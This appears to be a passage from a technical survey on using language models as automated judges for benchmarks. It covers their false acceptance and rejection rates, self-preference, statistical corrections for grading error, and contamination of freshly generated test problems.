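Suppose the task is to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A correct formal version says that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the translation leaves out "greater than n", then p = 3 works for every n, because 3 and 5 are both prime. The checker correctly accepts this proof, but a benchmark that counts it as a proof of the original claim has made a false acceptance. A person can rule this out by reading the formal statement. If a model translates every item and nobody reads the results, every new item carries this risk.

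### Judges with an answer key

An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer even when it is worded in a way that no fixed rule anticipated. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, tested models on mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and used GPT-5 only to decide whether each final answer was equivalent to the key. To check its decisions, they also graded the 227 items with whole-number answers by fixed rules. The rules could find a final answer in 70,431 of the 95,072 responses to these items, and GPT-5 agreed with the rules on 99.31% of those 70,431.

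The rules were probably wrong in most of the 483 disagreements between the judge and the rules. Only 20 came from the 44,982 responses that put the answer in a marked box or consisted of nothing but the answer. The other 463 arose when the rules had to take a number from an answer-like phrase or from the last line. They typically extracted an intermediate number from a long calculation, so exact match can reject a response that ends with the right answer.

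The 99.31% figure leaves out the cases where a judge is most useful. Nobody checked the judge on the 24,641 responses in which the rules found no answer, or on the 112 other items whose answers were fractions or symbolic expressions.

Comparing answers with an answer key is harder when the key is a paragraph of legal advice. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used questions about fire-safety law that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, with the agency's replies as the key. GPT-4o wrote answers and then graded them. Two of the researchers also graded them independently and agreed closely with each other.

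| | People judged it correct | People judged it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejected | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge wrongly rejected 15% of the correct answers (10.8% of all answers), giving it a sensitivity of 85%. Its specificity was about 97%. Most false rejections occurred when the agency's reply was brief and the model's answer gave more detail. False acceptances included generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

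Feng and colleagues found the same imbalance. Among 624 answers to factual questions, a judge given only the answer key made 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances, mostly because the key was incomplete. They then built a grader that also looks up facts about the question when an answer does not match the key. On a new set of answers, it gave more credit to correct answers than the best key-only judge did, but also more to wrong ones.

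Other judges err more often by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury*, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were false acceptances. That share depends partly on how many of the answers they graded were wrong, so it doesn't measure specificity, but it does mean that evaluators can't assume a judge errs on the strict side. If they have measured a judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, they can use a formula to correct the average score, but those rates may not hold for another judge or subject.

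### Judges that override the key

A judge may also ignore the key and rely on what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct keys with wrong ones. For example, they changed one key from the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to another person. They told each judge to grade by the key it was given. Half of the answers matched that key, so a judge that rejected every answer would be right 50% of the time.

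Thirteen judges were tested on four sets of questions. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for five of the judges on science questions, where the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Original key | Replaced key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 98.6% | 49.3% |
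| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the replacement key. GPT-4o did better when the replacement was more plausible, but its verdicts were still correct only 77.1% of the time. The gap almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge believed, so the judges could follow the instructions when they had no reason to disagree with the key. More detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step did not solve the problem. GPT-5's small drop suggests that a strong enough judge can largely avoid the problem, though larger models were not always better within a family.

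A judge that overrides the answer key can improve the grade. If the generator stored a false answer as the key, a judge that relies on its own knowledge may reject responses that match it. But relying on its own knowledge makes grading worse when the key is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, as with questions about yesterday's news, or when a puzzle has invented premises. For example, if a puzzle stipulates that all birds are mammals and asks whether a sparrow is a mammal, the correct answer is "yes", but a judge that relies on zoology will reject it.

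### Judges with a rubric, or with nothing

When a task has no single correct answer, the judge can check a response against a rubric, which lists what a good response should contain. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) measured how much difference a rubric makes. The benchmark has 273 conversations, each ending in a request that depends on something earlier. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy, then later asks for dessert recipes to make for her.

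A judge that saw only the conversation and the model's response agreed with experienced human raters 36% of the time. If this is the share of matching pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge did worse than a coin toss, possibly because it passed nearly everything. The best model on the benchmark succeeded only 41.4% of the time, so a judge that always said "pass" would usually disagree with the raters. The judge might approve a good recipe for almond cake because, like the tested model, it overlooked the user's nut allergy.

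Sirdeshmukh and colleagues then had people write a yes-or-no question for each item, such as whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. The judge could answer this from the final response alone, and agreement rose to 93%. But the question writers had already done the hard part, working out which earlier detail mattered. This makes the method unsuitable for a fully automated benchmark, and a model writing the questions might miss the allergy too. A question can also be too narrow. For example, a response that offers no recipes would pass because it contains no nuts.

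Results for rubric-based grading in law vary widely. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested assistants on questions about the European Union's AI Act and graded their answers with an automated judge that applied set criteria. A human reviewer checked a sample of 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them. This is encouraging, but a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors in 50 decisions.

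A committee of experienced adjudicators graded written judgments that models had produced for a Polish qualifying exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that an LLM judge's marks diverged substantially from the committee's.

*LegalScope* (2026) reports that its automated judge agreed strongly with human reviewers on exam questions that had reference answers. On real cases, two practising Chinese lawyers graded 280 answers, ten from each of 28 groups of models. The judge's marks had a correlation of only 0.31 with the lawyers' average marks for individual answers, but 0.70 when the marks were averaged for each group. Averaging cancels some of the judge's random errors, so a judge that is poor at grading single answers can still be of some use for comparing models. However, the judge's ranking of the groups had a correlation of only 0.46 with the lawyers'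 ranking.

### Grading the reasoning itself

A benchmark of reasoning may need to grade the argument as well as the answer, since a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can grade arguments in high-school mathematics. They had four models mark 224 students' solutions to 14 exam problems, using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. They also had models write 224 solutions to the same problems, imitating students. Experts marked both sets. The table shows how often each grading model's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points.

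| Judge | Students' solutions | Models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Ambiguity in the marking scheme does not explain these errors. When a second person marked 50 of the students' solutions, 82% of the marks were identical to the first person's and none differed by two points or more.

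The judges seem to have been too lenient, although the evidence comes from only one of them. Mao and colleagues examined 64 solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 cases the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave partial credit for missing reasoning. In another 20 it penalized gaps in the logic too lightly. For example, a student might find the point where a function's slope is zero and call it the maximum without checking that it is not a minimum. A lenient judge may give full marks because the conclusion happens to be right.

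In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) got what looks like the opposite result for German law. They chose 45 solutions to exam-style cases, 15 written by people unaided, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by models. Each solution received three blind reviews from a pool of five reviewers. The main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, used the same ten-part rubric and a reference solution.

The main test was whether the judge could replace a reviewer. It compared the judge with each reviewer in turn and counted how many the judge matched or beat, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. On human-written solutions, the judge met this standard against three of the five reviewers, which was enough to pass. On model-written solutions, it met the standard against none, and the correlation between its marks and the reviewers' average fell from 0.76 to 0.64.

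The judges did worse on people's work in mathematics but on models' work in law. Both can be true, partly because the studies used different standards. Mao and colleagues measured the distance from a mark on which human graders almost agree, while Nagl and colleagues compared the judge with reviewers who often disagree. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest of three reviews of the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The judge was typically 10.8 points from the reviewers' average, well within that range, but an error of the same relative size would be unacceptable in mathematics.

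The model-written solutions also differed between the two studies. In the mathematics study, models of varying ability imitated students, but their mistakes fell into tight clusters, while the students' mistakes were more varied. Mao and colleagues found that a language model could predict the next step in the models' faulty passages much better than in the students'. In the law study, models tried to write the best solution possible. They typically failed by writing long answers that barely applied the law to the facts, or well-organised answers that relied on the wrong law. Such an answer looks good, so it could mislead a judge more than a student's obviously muddled one would. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

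There are simpler explanations for part of each result. The students' solutions were handwritten, and software transcribed them for the judges. Mao and colleagues removed solutions with serious transcription errors, but smaller errors may have remained. In the law study, reviewers had marked an average of only about nine model-written solutions each, far fewer than the 50 to 100 that the test's designers recommend. With so few, a judge can fail simply because there is too little evidence that it matches any reviewer. The pass on human-written solutions is uncertain for the same reason.

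A benchmark of language models only has to grade model-written solutions, so the results on those matter most. In mathematics, they were easier to grade than the others, but the best judge was still off by at least two points on one in eight of them.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give its own answers, or those of closely related models, higher marks than they deserve. A judge shows self-preference if it exceeds human marks by more on its own answers than on other models' answers. A high mark alone is not evidence of this, because the judge's answers may really be better. For example, if people give models A and B 70 points each, and A as judge gives itself 78 and B 71, then A overrates its own answers by 7 points more than B's.

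The fire-safety study cannot show whether GPT-4o favored its own answers when grading, because humans checked its grading only on those answers. GPT-4o was stricter than the human graders, but it might have been stricter still with another model's answers.

Nagl and colleagues argue that self-preference had little effect on their results. The ranking of the 12 tested systems hardly changed when they re-marked the answers with judges from other companies, which is good evidence against a large bias towards one company's models. They also found that the judge agreed less with people on model-written solutions, and argue that such a bias would have the opposite effect. This argument is weaker, because a judge that gave related models extra marks would also agree less with people about them.

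Park and colleagues hid the names of the tested models, which is a sensible precaution. It may not be enough for long answers, because a judge could still favour some for their style. The risk is smaller when the judge only has to decide whether two numbers are equal.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

When nobody has graded the answers by hand, whether a second judge is a useful check depends on how the two judges' errors are related. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of answers and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only 80% of the time, so the second judge adds no information. Agreement on an answer does not show which case applies.

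Automated judges can make the same errors because they may have learned from similar text and usually receive the same instructions and answer key. Feng and colleagues found 26 factually correct answers that the dataset's labels marked wrong. Judges given only the key scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts averaged between 0.65 and 0.78. Adding judges with the same incomplete key would produce more agreement on the wrong grade.

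Nagl and colleagues found that five other judges ranked the 12 systems almost exactly as GPT-5.4 mini did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. Yet all six judges did worse on the replacement test when the solutions came from models. Their agreement shows that the ranking does not depend on which of them is used, but all six could share a bias that affects it.

Consistent marks from a single judge give even less assurance. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models mark 300 responses three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%. But their marks correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, who agreed closely with one another. Newer judges may be much more consistent and agree much better with humans, but repeating the grading will still not reveal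 their systematic errors.

### Testing judges with planted errors

Another way to test a judge without human grades is to put a known error into a text and see whether the judge finds it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one turn, and the other is meant to have none.

The software first picks a document, a type of user, a type of flaw and the turn where the flaw will appear. GPT-5.5 then plans and writes both conversations. The assistant may contradict itself, evade the question, give a confusing answer, invent something the document does not support, forget an earlier instruction, fail to ask about an ambiguous request, or refuse a question it could answer. For example, a user might ask at the start for figures from 2023 only, and the assistant might include one from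 2022 three turns later.

GPT-5.5 writes the better conversation separately instead of correcting a copy of the flawed one, because a judge could find the flaw in a corrected pair by looking for the one passage that differs. The better conversation also includes a situation where the assistant could easily make a similar mistake. For example, if the flaw is an invented answer, the user in the better conversation also asks something that the document does not cover, and the assistant says so.

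The judge has to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. With five turns and seven types of flaw, random guessing would succeed about once in 2 × 5 × 7 = 70 tries, compared with once in two if the judge only had to pick the better conversation.

The planted flaw is a reliable answer key only if it actually appears and is the only error, so a model checked that each pair followed its plan and that the document supported every other factual claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues then removed 118 pairs on which the judges were all right or all wrong, because these pairs don't distinguish between judges. They labelled a random 120 of the remaining 703 by hand and found 17 (14%) with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest pairs. They removed these 17 and the hardest 5% of the rest, which left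 652.

Some bad labels almost certainly remain. If the audited sample is typical, about 83 of the 583 unaudited pairs also had a problem. Even if the 34 pairs removed for difficulty were all among those 83, about 49 would be left, or 7% to 8% of the final benchmark.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 21 judges, and GPT-5.5, which had written the items, came second. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the items instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference. Unlike in the usual kind, a judge could not gain by favouring its own writing, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. A likelier explanation is that a model is better at recognising flaws it planted itself. Either way, a judge should not be tested only on errors it wrote.

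Planted errors test a judge only on the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant. Tang and colleagues left out plain factual errors as a category because they wanted problems typical of long conversations. None of their seven types is a faulty calculation or an invalid deduction, the errors that a judge of reasoning most needs to catch. The flaws were also produced by a model instructed to make them, and the mathematics study found that judges can do much better on models' imitations of student errors than on real student errors.

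The format also makes the task easier by revealing that exactly one of the two conversations is flawed, information that a judge grading single answers doesn't have. The test therefore cannot measure how often a judge would find fault with a sound conversation. When Tang and colleagues had the judges rate each conversation separately from 1 to 10, the ranking of the judges changed noticeably, with a correlation of 0.81 between the two rankings.

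Finally, removing the pairs that every judge got wrong also removes any error that all 21 judges share. Some of those pairs probably had bad labels, but others may have contained real flaws that no judge detected. A person would have to read the pairs to tell which were which.

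## How far do grading errors distort scores, and can they be corrected without human labels?

A judge's errors tend to push low scores up and high scores down. They can also reverse a ranking if the judge errs more often on one model's answers than on another's. Evaluators can correct a score if they know the judge's error rates, but they normally estimate those rates from human-graded answers. Any correction method without human labels has to assume something about the judge that evaluators cannot check from the judge's verdicts alone.

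### From true accuracy to reported score

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. Correct answers make up a share θ of the total, and the judge accepts a share q₁ of them. It also wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of the remaining answers. The expected score is therefore

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that marks 90% of correct answers as correct (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of incorrect answers as incorrect (q₀ = 0.7). If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score from this judge is p = 0.6θ + 0.3.

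| True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |

The judge overstates accuracy below 75% and understates it above. It also multiplies every gap in accuracy by q₀ + q₁ − 1, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. This quantity, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

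### How the ranking can reverse

As with faulty items, grading errors preserve the models' ranking if the error rates are the same for every model and J is positive, but may change it if the rates differ. The rates would differ, for example, if model B's wrong answers were more persuasive than model A's, so that the judge accepted more of them.

| | True accuracy | q₁ | q₀ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
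| Model A | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Model B | 45% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 62.5% |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a weak judge can reverse an entire ranking. The proof covers yes-or-no questions where the judge uses its own answers as the key, and it assumes that every model correctly answers every question the judge does. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and ten more, and model B gets all 100 right. The judge agrees with A on 90 questions, including ten that both get wrong, but with B on only 80. A correct answer key would prevent this. Real models also don't fit the assumption exactly. When Llama 3 70B judged ten stronger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, it scrambled their ranking without fully reversing it.

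An automated judge can agree closely with human graders and still rank models incorrectly. A judge that agrees with them on 95% of each model's answers could overstate one model's score by five points and understate another's by five. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than ten points.

### Correcting a score with human labels

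Solving the formula for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p̂ is the score the judge reported. With the judge above, a score of 54% becomes (0.54 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 40%.

In practice, evaluators estimate q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the judge have graded. If people found m₁ of these answers correct and m₀ incorrect, and the judge alone graded n others, Lee and colleagues give this confidence interval for the true accuracy:

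θ̃ + d ± z × √[p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ + (1 − θ̃)² q̃₀(1 − q̃₀)/m̃₀ + θ̃² q̃₁(1 − q̃₁)/m̃₁] / (q̃₀ + q̃₁ − 1)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The tildes mark small-sample adjustments. For instance, q̃₀ and q̃₁ come from adding one right and one wrong verdict to each group, so m̃₀ = m₀ + 2 and m̃₁ = m₁ + 2. Similarly, ñ = n + z² and p̃ = (np̂ + z²/2)/ñ. θ̃ is the corrected score recalculated from these values, and the interval's centre shifts by

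d = 2z² × [θ̃ q̃₁(1 − q̃₁)/m̃₁ − (1 − θ̃) q̃₀(1 − q̃₀)/m̃₀]

The interval excludes values below 0 or above 1. Grading more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term under the square root, and shrinking the other two requires more human labels. A small J magnifies all three terms.

In one example, the judge has the same error rates as before and accepts 30% of the answers in a very large test set. Lee and colleagues report that an interval shorter than 0.1 takes about 200 human-labelled cases, split evenly between correct and incorrect answers. This case is unusually easy because a model that got everything wrong would also score 30% with this judge, so the corrected score is 0 and about half the interval is cut off at zero. Even so, the formula gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13 with 100 cases of each kind, and getting below 0.1 takes nearly 200 of each.

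A mid-range score needs more labels. If the judge's score is 60%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 50%, an interval that short takes about 640 labels. People could reach the same precision by grading a random sample of about 385 answers and ignoring the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better than human grading alone. If q₀ and q₁ both equal q and both the judged set and the calibration set are large, θ must lie within

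1/2 ± √[1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)]

For q = 0.9, a true accuracy between about 17% and 83% qualifies. Below q ≈ 0.85, no accuracy does. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, was good enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another test of response quality.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a pass mark instead of a score. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails less than 10% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of sound answers. To pass, the model must have fewer than 0.05 + (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.10 = 13.5% of its answers flagged, with some allowance for sampling error.

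These corrections assume the human grades are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the grades contain errors, calibration measures the judge's agreement with the annotators rather than its accuracy. Evaluators can correct for annotator errors, but only if they know the annotators' error rates and if the judge's errors are independent of the annotators'. If people grade against a wrong answer key, the correction will reproduce the key's mistakes.

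### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average score on a large set of answers, then adds the average difference between human and judge grades on a smaller set. If the judge accepts 60% of 10,000 answers, and on 200 of them people accept 48% and the judge accepts 59%, the estimate is 60 + (48 − 59) = 49%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its grades correlate poorly with the human ones. With the best weight, its estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

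Prediction-powered inference and the Rogan–Gladen correction can disagree if the calibration answers differ from the test answers. If the model's true accuracy on the test is 50%, the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 marks 60% of its answers correct. If only 25% of the calibration answers are correct, the judge marks 45% of them correct, an overstatement of 20 points. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 20 points from 60% and gets 40%. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses only q₀ and q₁ from the calibration set, which have not changed, and gets the correct 50%. It loses this advantage if the judge's error rates differ between the two sets.

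### Calibrating on one model and grading another

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one calibration set for every model, which would save a great deal of labelling, can give badly wrong results. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large then judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the final answer letter. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

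| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. With a shared calibration, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides the difference in raw scores by J. J was about 0.38 for Qwen, so the correction widened Gemma's false deficit from 12.7 points to 33. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overstated the lead. Fiedler proves that PPI++ reduces to the Rogan–Gladen correction when models share a calibration, so switching formulas does not remove the problem.

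Some of the judge's apparent errors may not have been errors. Its instructions were to accept only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but the human-made key covered only the final letter. A judge that rejected bad reasoning behind an answer that was correct by luck would therefore be counted as wrong.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the bias exactly for a large sample. If the calibration set gives q₁ and q₀, but the true rates for the model being graded are q₁* and q₀*, the corrected score is off by

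B = [θ(q₁* − q₁) + (1 − θ)(q₀ − q₀*)] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the earlier example, calibrating on model A gives A its true score of 50%. Model B's score is too high by 0.55 × (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.7, or about 16 points, so B gets about 61% instead of its true 45%. The correction widens B's false lead from 7.5 points to almost 11. The theorem assumes that the judge treats two responses alike if they have the same correctness and the same relevant features, such as length. The bias arises because models differ in those features.

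The length of an attempt could alone have a large effect on grading errors. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three judges that grade web agents. The judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of attempts but 18% to 48% on the longest, though the analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop. Taking the majority vote of several gradings by the same judge is no general solution, because it makes the judge more consistently wrong on the kinds of response it usually misjudges.

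Their preferred solution is a random human audit. People check each response with a known probability, and each correction is weighted by the inverse of that probability. If people check 10% of the responses, each correction counts ten times. The resulting estimate is unbiased however the judge behaves, provided that the human grades are right. In a simulated contest between four agents, a single shared calibration never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts, while random audits kept the bias below 0.3 points.

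### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues ask how much any unbiased method can gain from unlimited judge grades. They show that the effective number of human labels grows by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge grades. They then prove that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the model is correct. The factor is therefore at most two. An evaluator who would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

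The gain can be smaller. If a model is right 90% of the time and the judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity, ρ² is about 0.39 and the factor is 1.64, so 500 human labels combined with the judge's grades give at most the precision of 820 human labels alone. On MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot responses, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

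The theorem assumes that grades are either right or wrong, that the human-labeled answers are a random sample, and that the method uses only the grades. If the judge reports a probability instead of a verdict, the limit still holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge is no better than the model, though using probabilities helps somewhat in practice. Sampling some kinds of question more heavily can also help, but in further tests it rarely gained more than a factor of two on strong models.

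The clearest way around this limit is to use tasks that are much easier to grade than to solve. If the judge's error rate is only ε times the model's, the limit rises to 2/ε. If the model fails 20% of the items and the judge misgrades 1%, the limit is 40, and the actual gain is about 17 when the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers. Judges that compare a short answer with a correct answer key can be that accurate, so they can save many human labels. A judge that assesses a proof without a reference is much closer to the case the theorem describes.

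### What the verdicts alone can reveal

Without human labels, the judges' verdicts may be compatible with any accuracy. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for any number of judges and repeated prompts, provided that the judges' errors may depend on one another in any way. If nine judges all accept the same 70% of answers, the model may have got 70% right and the judges made no errors, or it may have got 20% right and the judges responded to something unrelated to correctness. Assuming that judges accept right answers at least as often as wrong ones does not help, because a judge that accepts both equally often still meets that assumption.

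Accuracy becomes recoverable if there are three judges whose errors are independent of one another. Ameur and colleagues set out the conditions: each judge must be better than chance, and the model must get some answers right and some wrong. Let c₁₂ be the covariance between the verdicts of judges 1 and 2, and likewise c₁₃ and c₂₃. Let T be the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own acceptance rates. Then

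T² / (c₁₂ c₁₃ c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

Everything on the left side of the equation can be calculated from the judges' verdicts. If the left side is 2.25, θ is either 20% or 80%. T is negative when the model is right more than half the time, so a negative T means θ is 80% and a positive T means it is 20%. Verdicts from only two judges generally do not provide enough information to determine θ.

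The formula's weak point is its assumption that judges err independently. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In the extreme case, if three judges always gave the same verdict and accepted 60% of the answers, the formula would estimate θ at 60% and rate the judges as perfect. Milder dependence distorts the estimate less. In one simulation by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the three-judge estimate grew from 0.9 to 3.4 points as dependence increased, while a human audit of 10% of the responses kept it below one point.

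Repeated verdicts from one judge can also be used to make an estimate if they fit an assumed statistical pattern. The model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) requires the judge to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. One small judge barely met this condition, accepting about 88% of right answers and 79% of wrong ones. The estimate becomes less reliable as the gap between these two rates shrinks.

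Disagreement between judges gives some information about their error rates without assuming that their errors are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) looks for every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their responses. For example, if two judges mark answers right or wrong and disagree on 30% of them, at least one judge must be wrong on 15% or more.

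### Assuming only bounds on the judge's errors

An evaluator may not know a judge's exact error rates but may have good reason to think they are below some limit. Chen and colleagues show that if the sensitivity is at least a and the specificity at least b, then

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

The lower limit is never below 0, and the upper limit is never above 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, a reported score of 60% means the true accuracy is between 43% and 67%. Raising both bounds to 0.95 narrows the range to between 58% and 63%. Neither range can be narrowed further using only the reported score and the bounds. The result holds even if grading errors are not independent, but it ignores sampling error and fails if either bound is wrong.

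Wide ranges for true accuracy rarely show which model is better. Under the looser bounds, a model with a reported score of 54% has a true accuracy between 34% and 60%, which overlaps heavily with the range for the model with a reported score of 60%. Ranking the two requires either tighter bounds or the assumption that the judge treats both models alike.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, get more out of a small set of human labels by bounding the judge's error rates. Their method finds the failure rate, and the judge error rates within those bounds, that best fit all the grades. The bounds come from the human-labelled answers, so the method still needs human labels. Even if the bounds were known without any human grades, many combinations of rates within them would fit the judge's verdicts equally well.

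The theorem by Dorner and colleagues does not apply to this method because it accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. On real data, the method gave small but useful improvements. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best alternatives, or about 30% lower when it also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence.

The theory behind Shen and colleagues' method covers a simpler version that fixes the judge's error rates at single values and assumes large samples. If those values are slightly wrong, collecting more data does not remove the bias, so an unbiased method eventually does better. When the model fails on 10% of the items, an error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed rate of detected failures. Shen and colleagues have not proved that their actual method, which estimates ranges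 for these rates from the same labels it then analyses, behaves the same way.

### Separating quality from style

Some judges prefer long or elaborate answers. A common remedy is to estimate this preference from many comparisons between answers and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that such comparisons cannot reveal how much of an answer's success comes from its length. In the usual model, the chance that answer a beats answer b depends on

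θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

Here θ is an answer's quality, x is its length, c is the judge's preference for length and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. If every answer's quality rises by δ times its length and c falls by δ, all the predicted results stay the same. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the judge favors length or the longer answers are better, and collecting 26 times as many added no information about which was true.

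The proof assumes that each answer has its own unknown quality and one fixed length. It does not apply to position bias, because an evaluator can show the same pair in both orders. Existing corrections for length get a definite result only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated, and they can make grading less accurate when that assumption is false. On SummEval, a set of summaries that people have rated, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

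A small set of trusted labels can show whether a correction helps. With at least ten labelled comparisons, Xu and colleagues' test never switched on a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But those trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the test could still switch one on up to 6% of the time.

The other solution, which needs no human labels, is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version, so that any preference between them must come from the style. This restored the missing information in all 24 sets of answers on which Xu and colleagues first tried it. It works only if the two versions are equally good, which is easy to arrange for padded lists of facts but harder for a proof, where a model that expands the argument may repair a gap or introduce an error. It also measures only the judge's preferences about the features that the evaluator chose to vary, so it cannot estimate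 the judge's overall sensitivity or specificity.

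## Do freshly generated problems prevent contamination?

Generating fresh problems can ensure that a model has not seen the exact test items. The model may still have been trained on the puzzle they came from, or on thousands of other items from the same generator. Whether that matters depends on what the score is meant to measure.

### Five things a model may have met before

| What the model has met | Example | Does fresh generation remove it? |
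|---|---|---|
| The item | The exact liar puzzle about Ada, Ben and Cleo | Yes, if the generator rarely repeats itself |
| The seed task | A famous riddle that the builder adapted | No |
| The source document | The textbook chapter behind a question | Only if the document is new too |
| The template | The same problem with other names and numbers | No |
| The generator, as a training environment | Thousands of practice puzzles from the same program | No |

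Problem generators can produce the same items more than once. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, removed 13,664 duplicate training puzzles from Enigmata, a suite of 36 families of generated puzzles, before training models on it. In the crossword family, 84.8% of the clue-and-answer pairs in the test data also appeared word for word in the training data, because the program filled its new grids from a fixed pool of clues.

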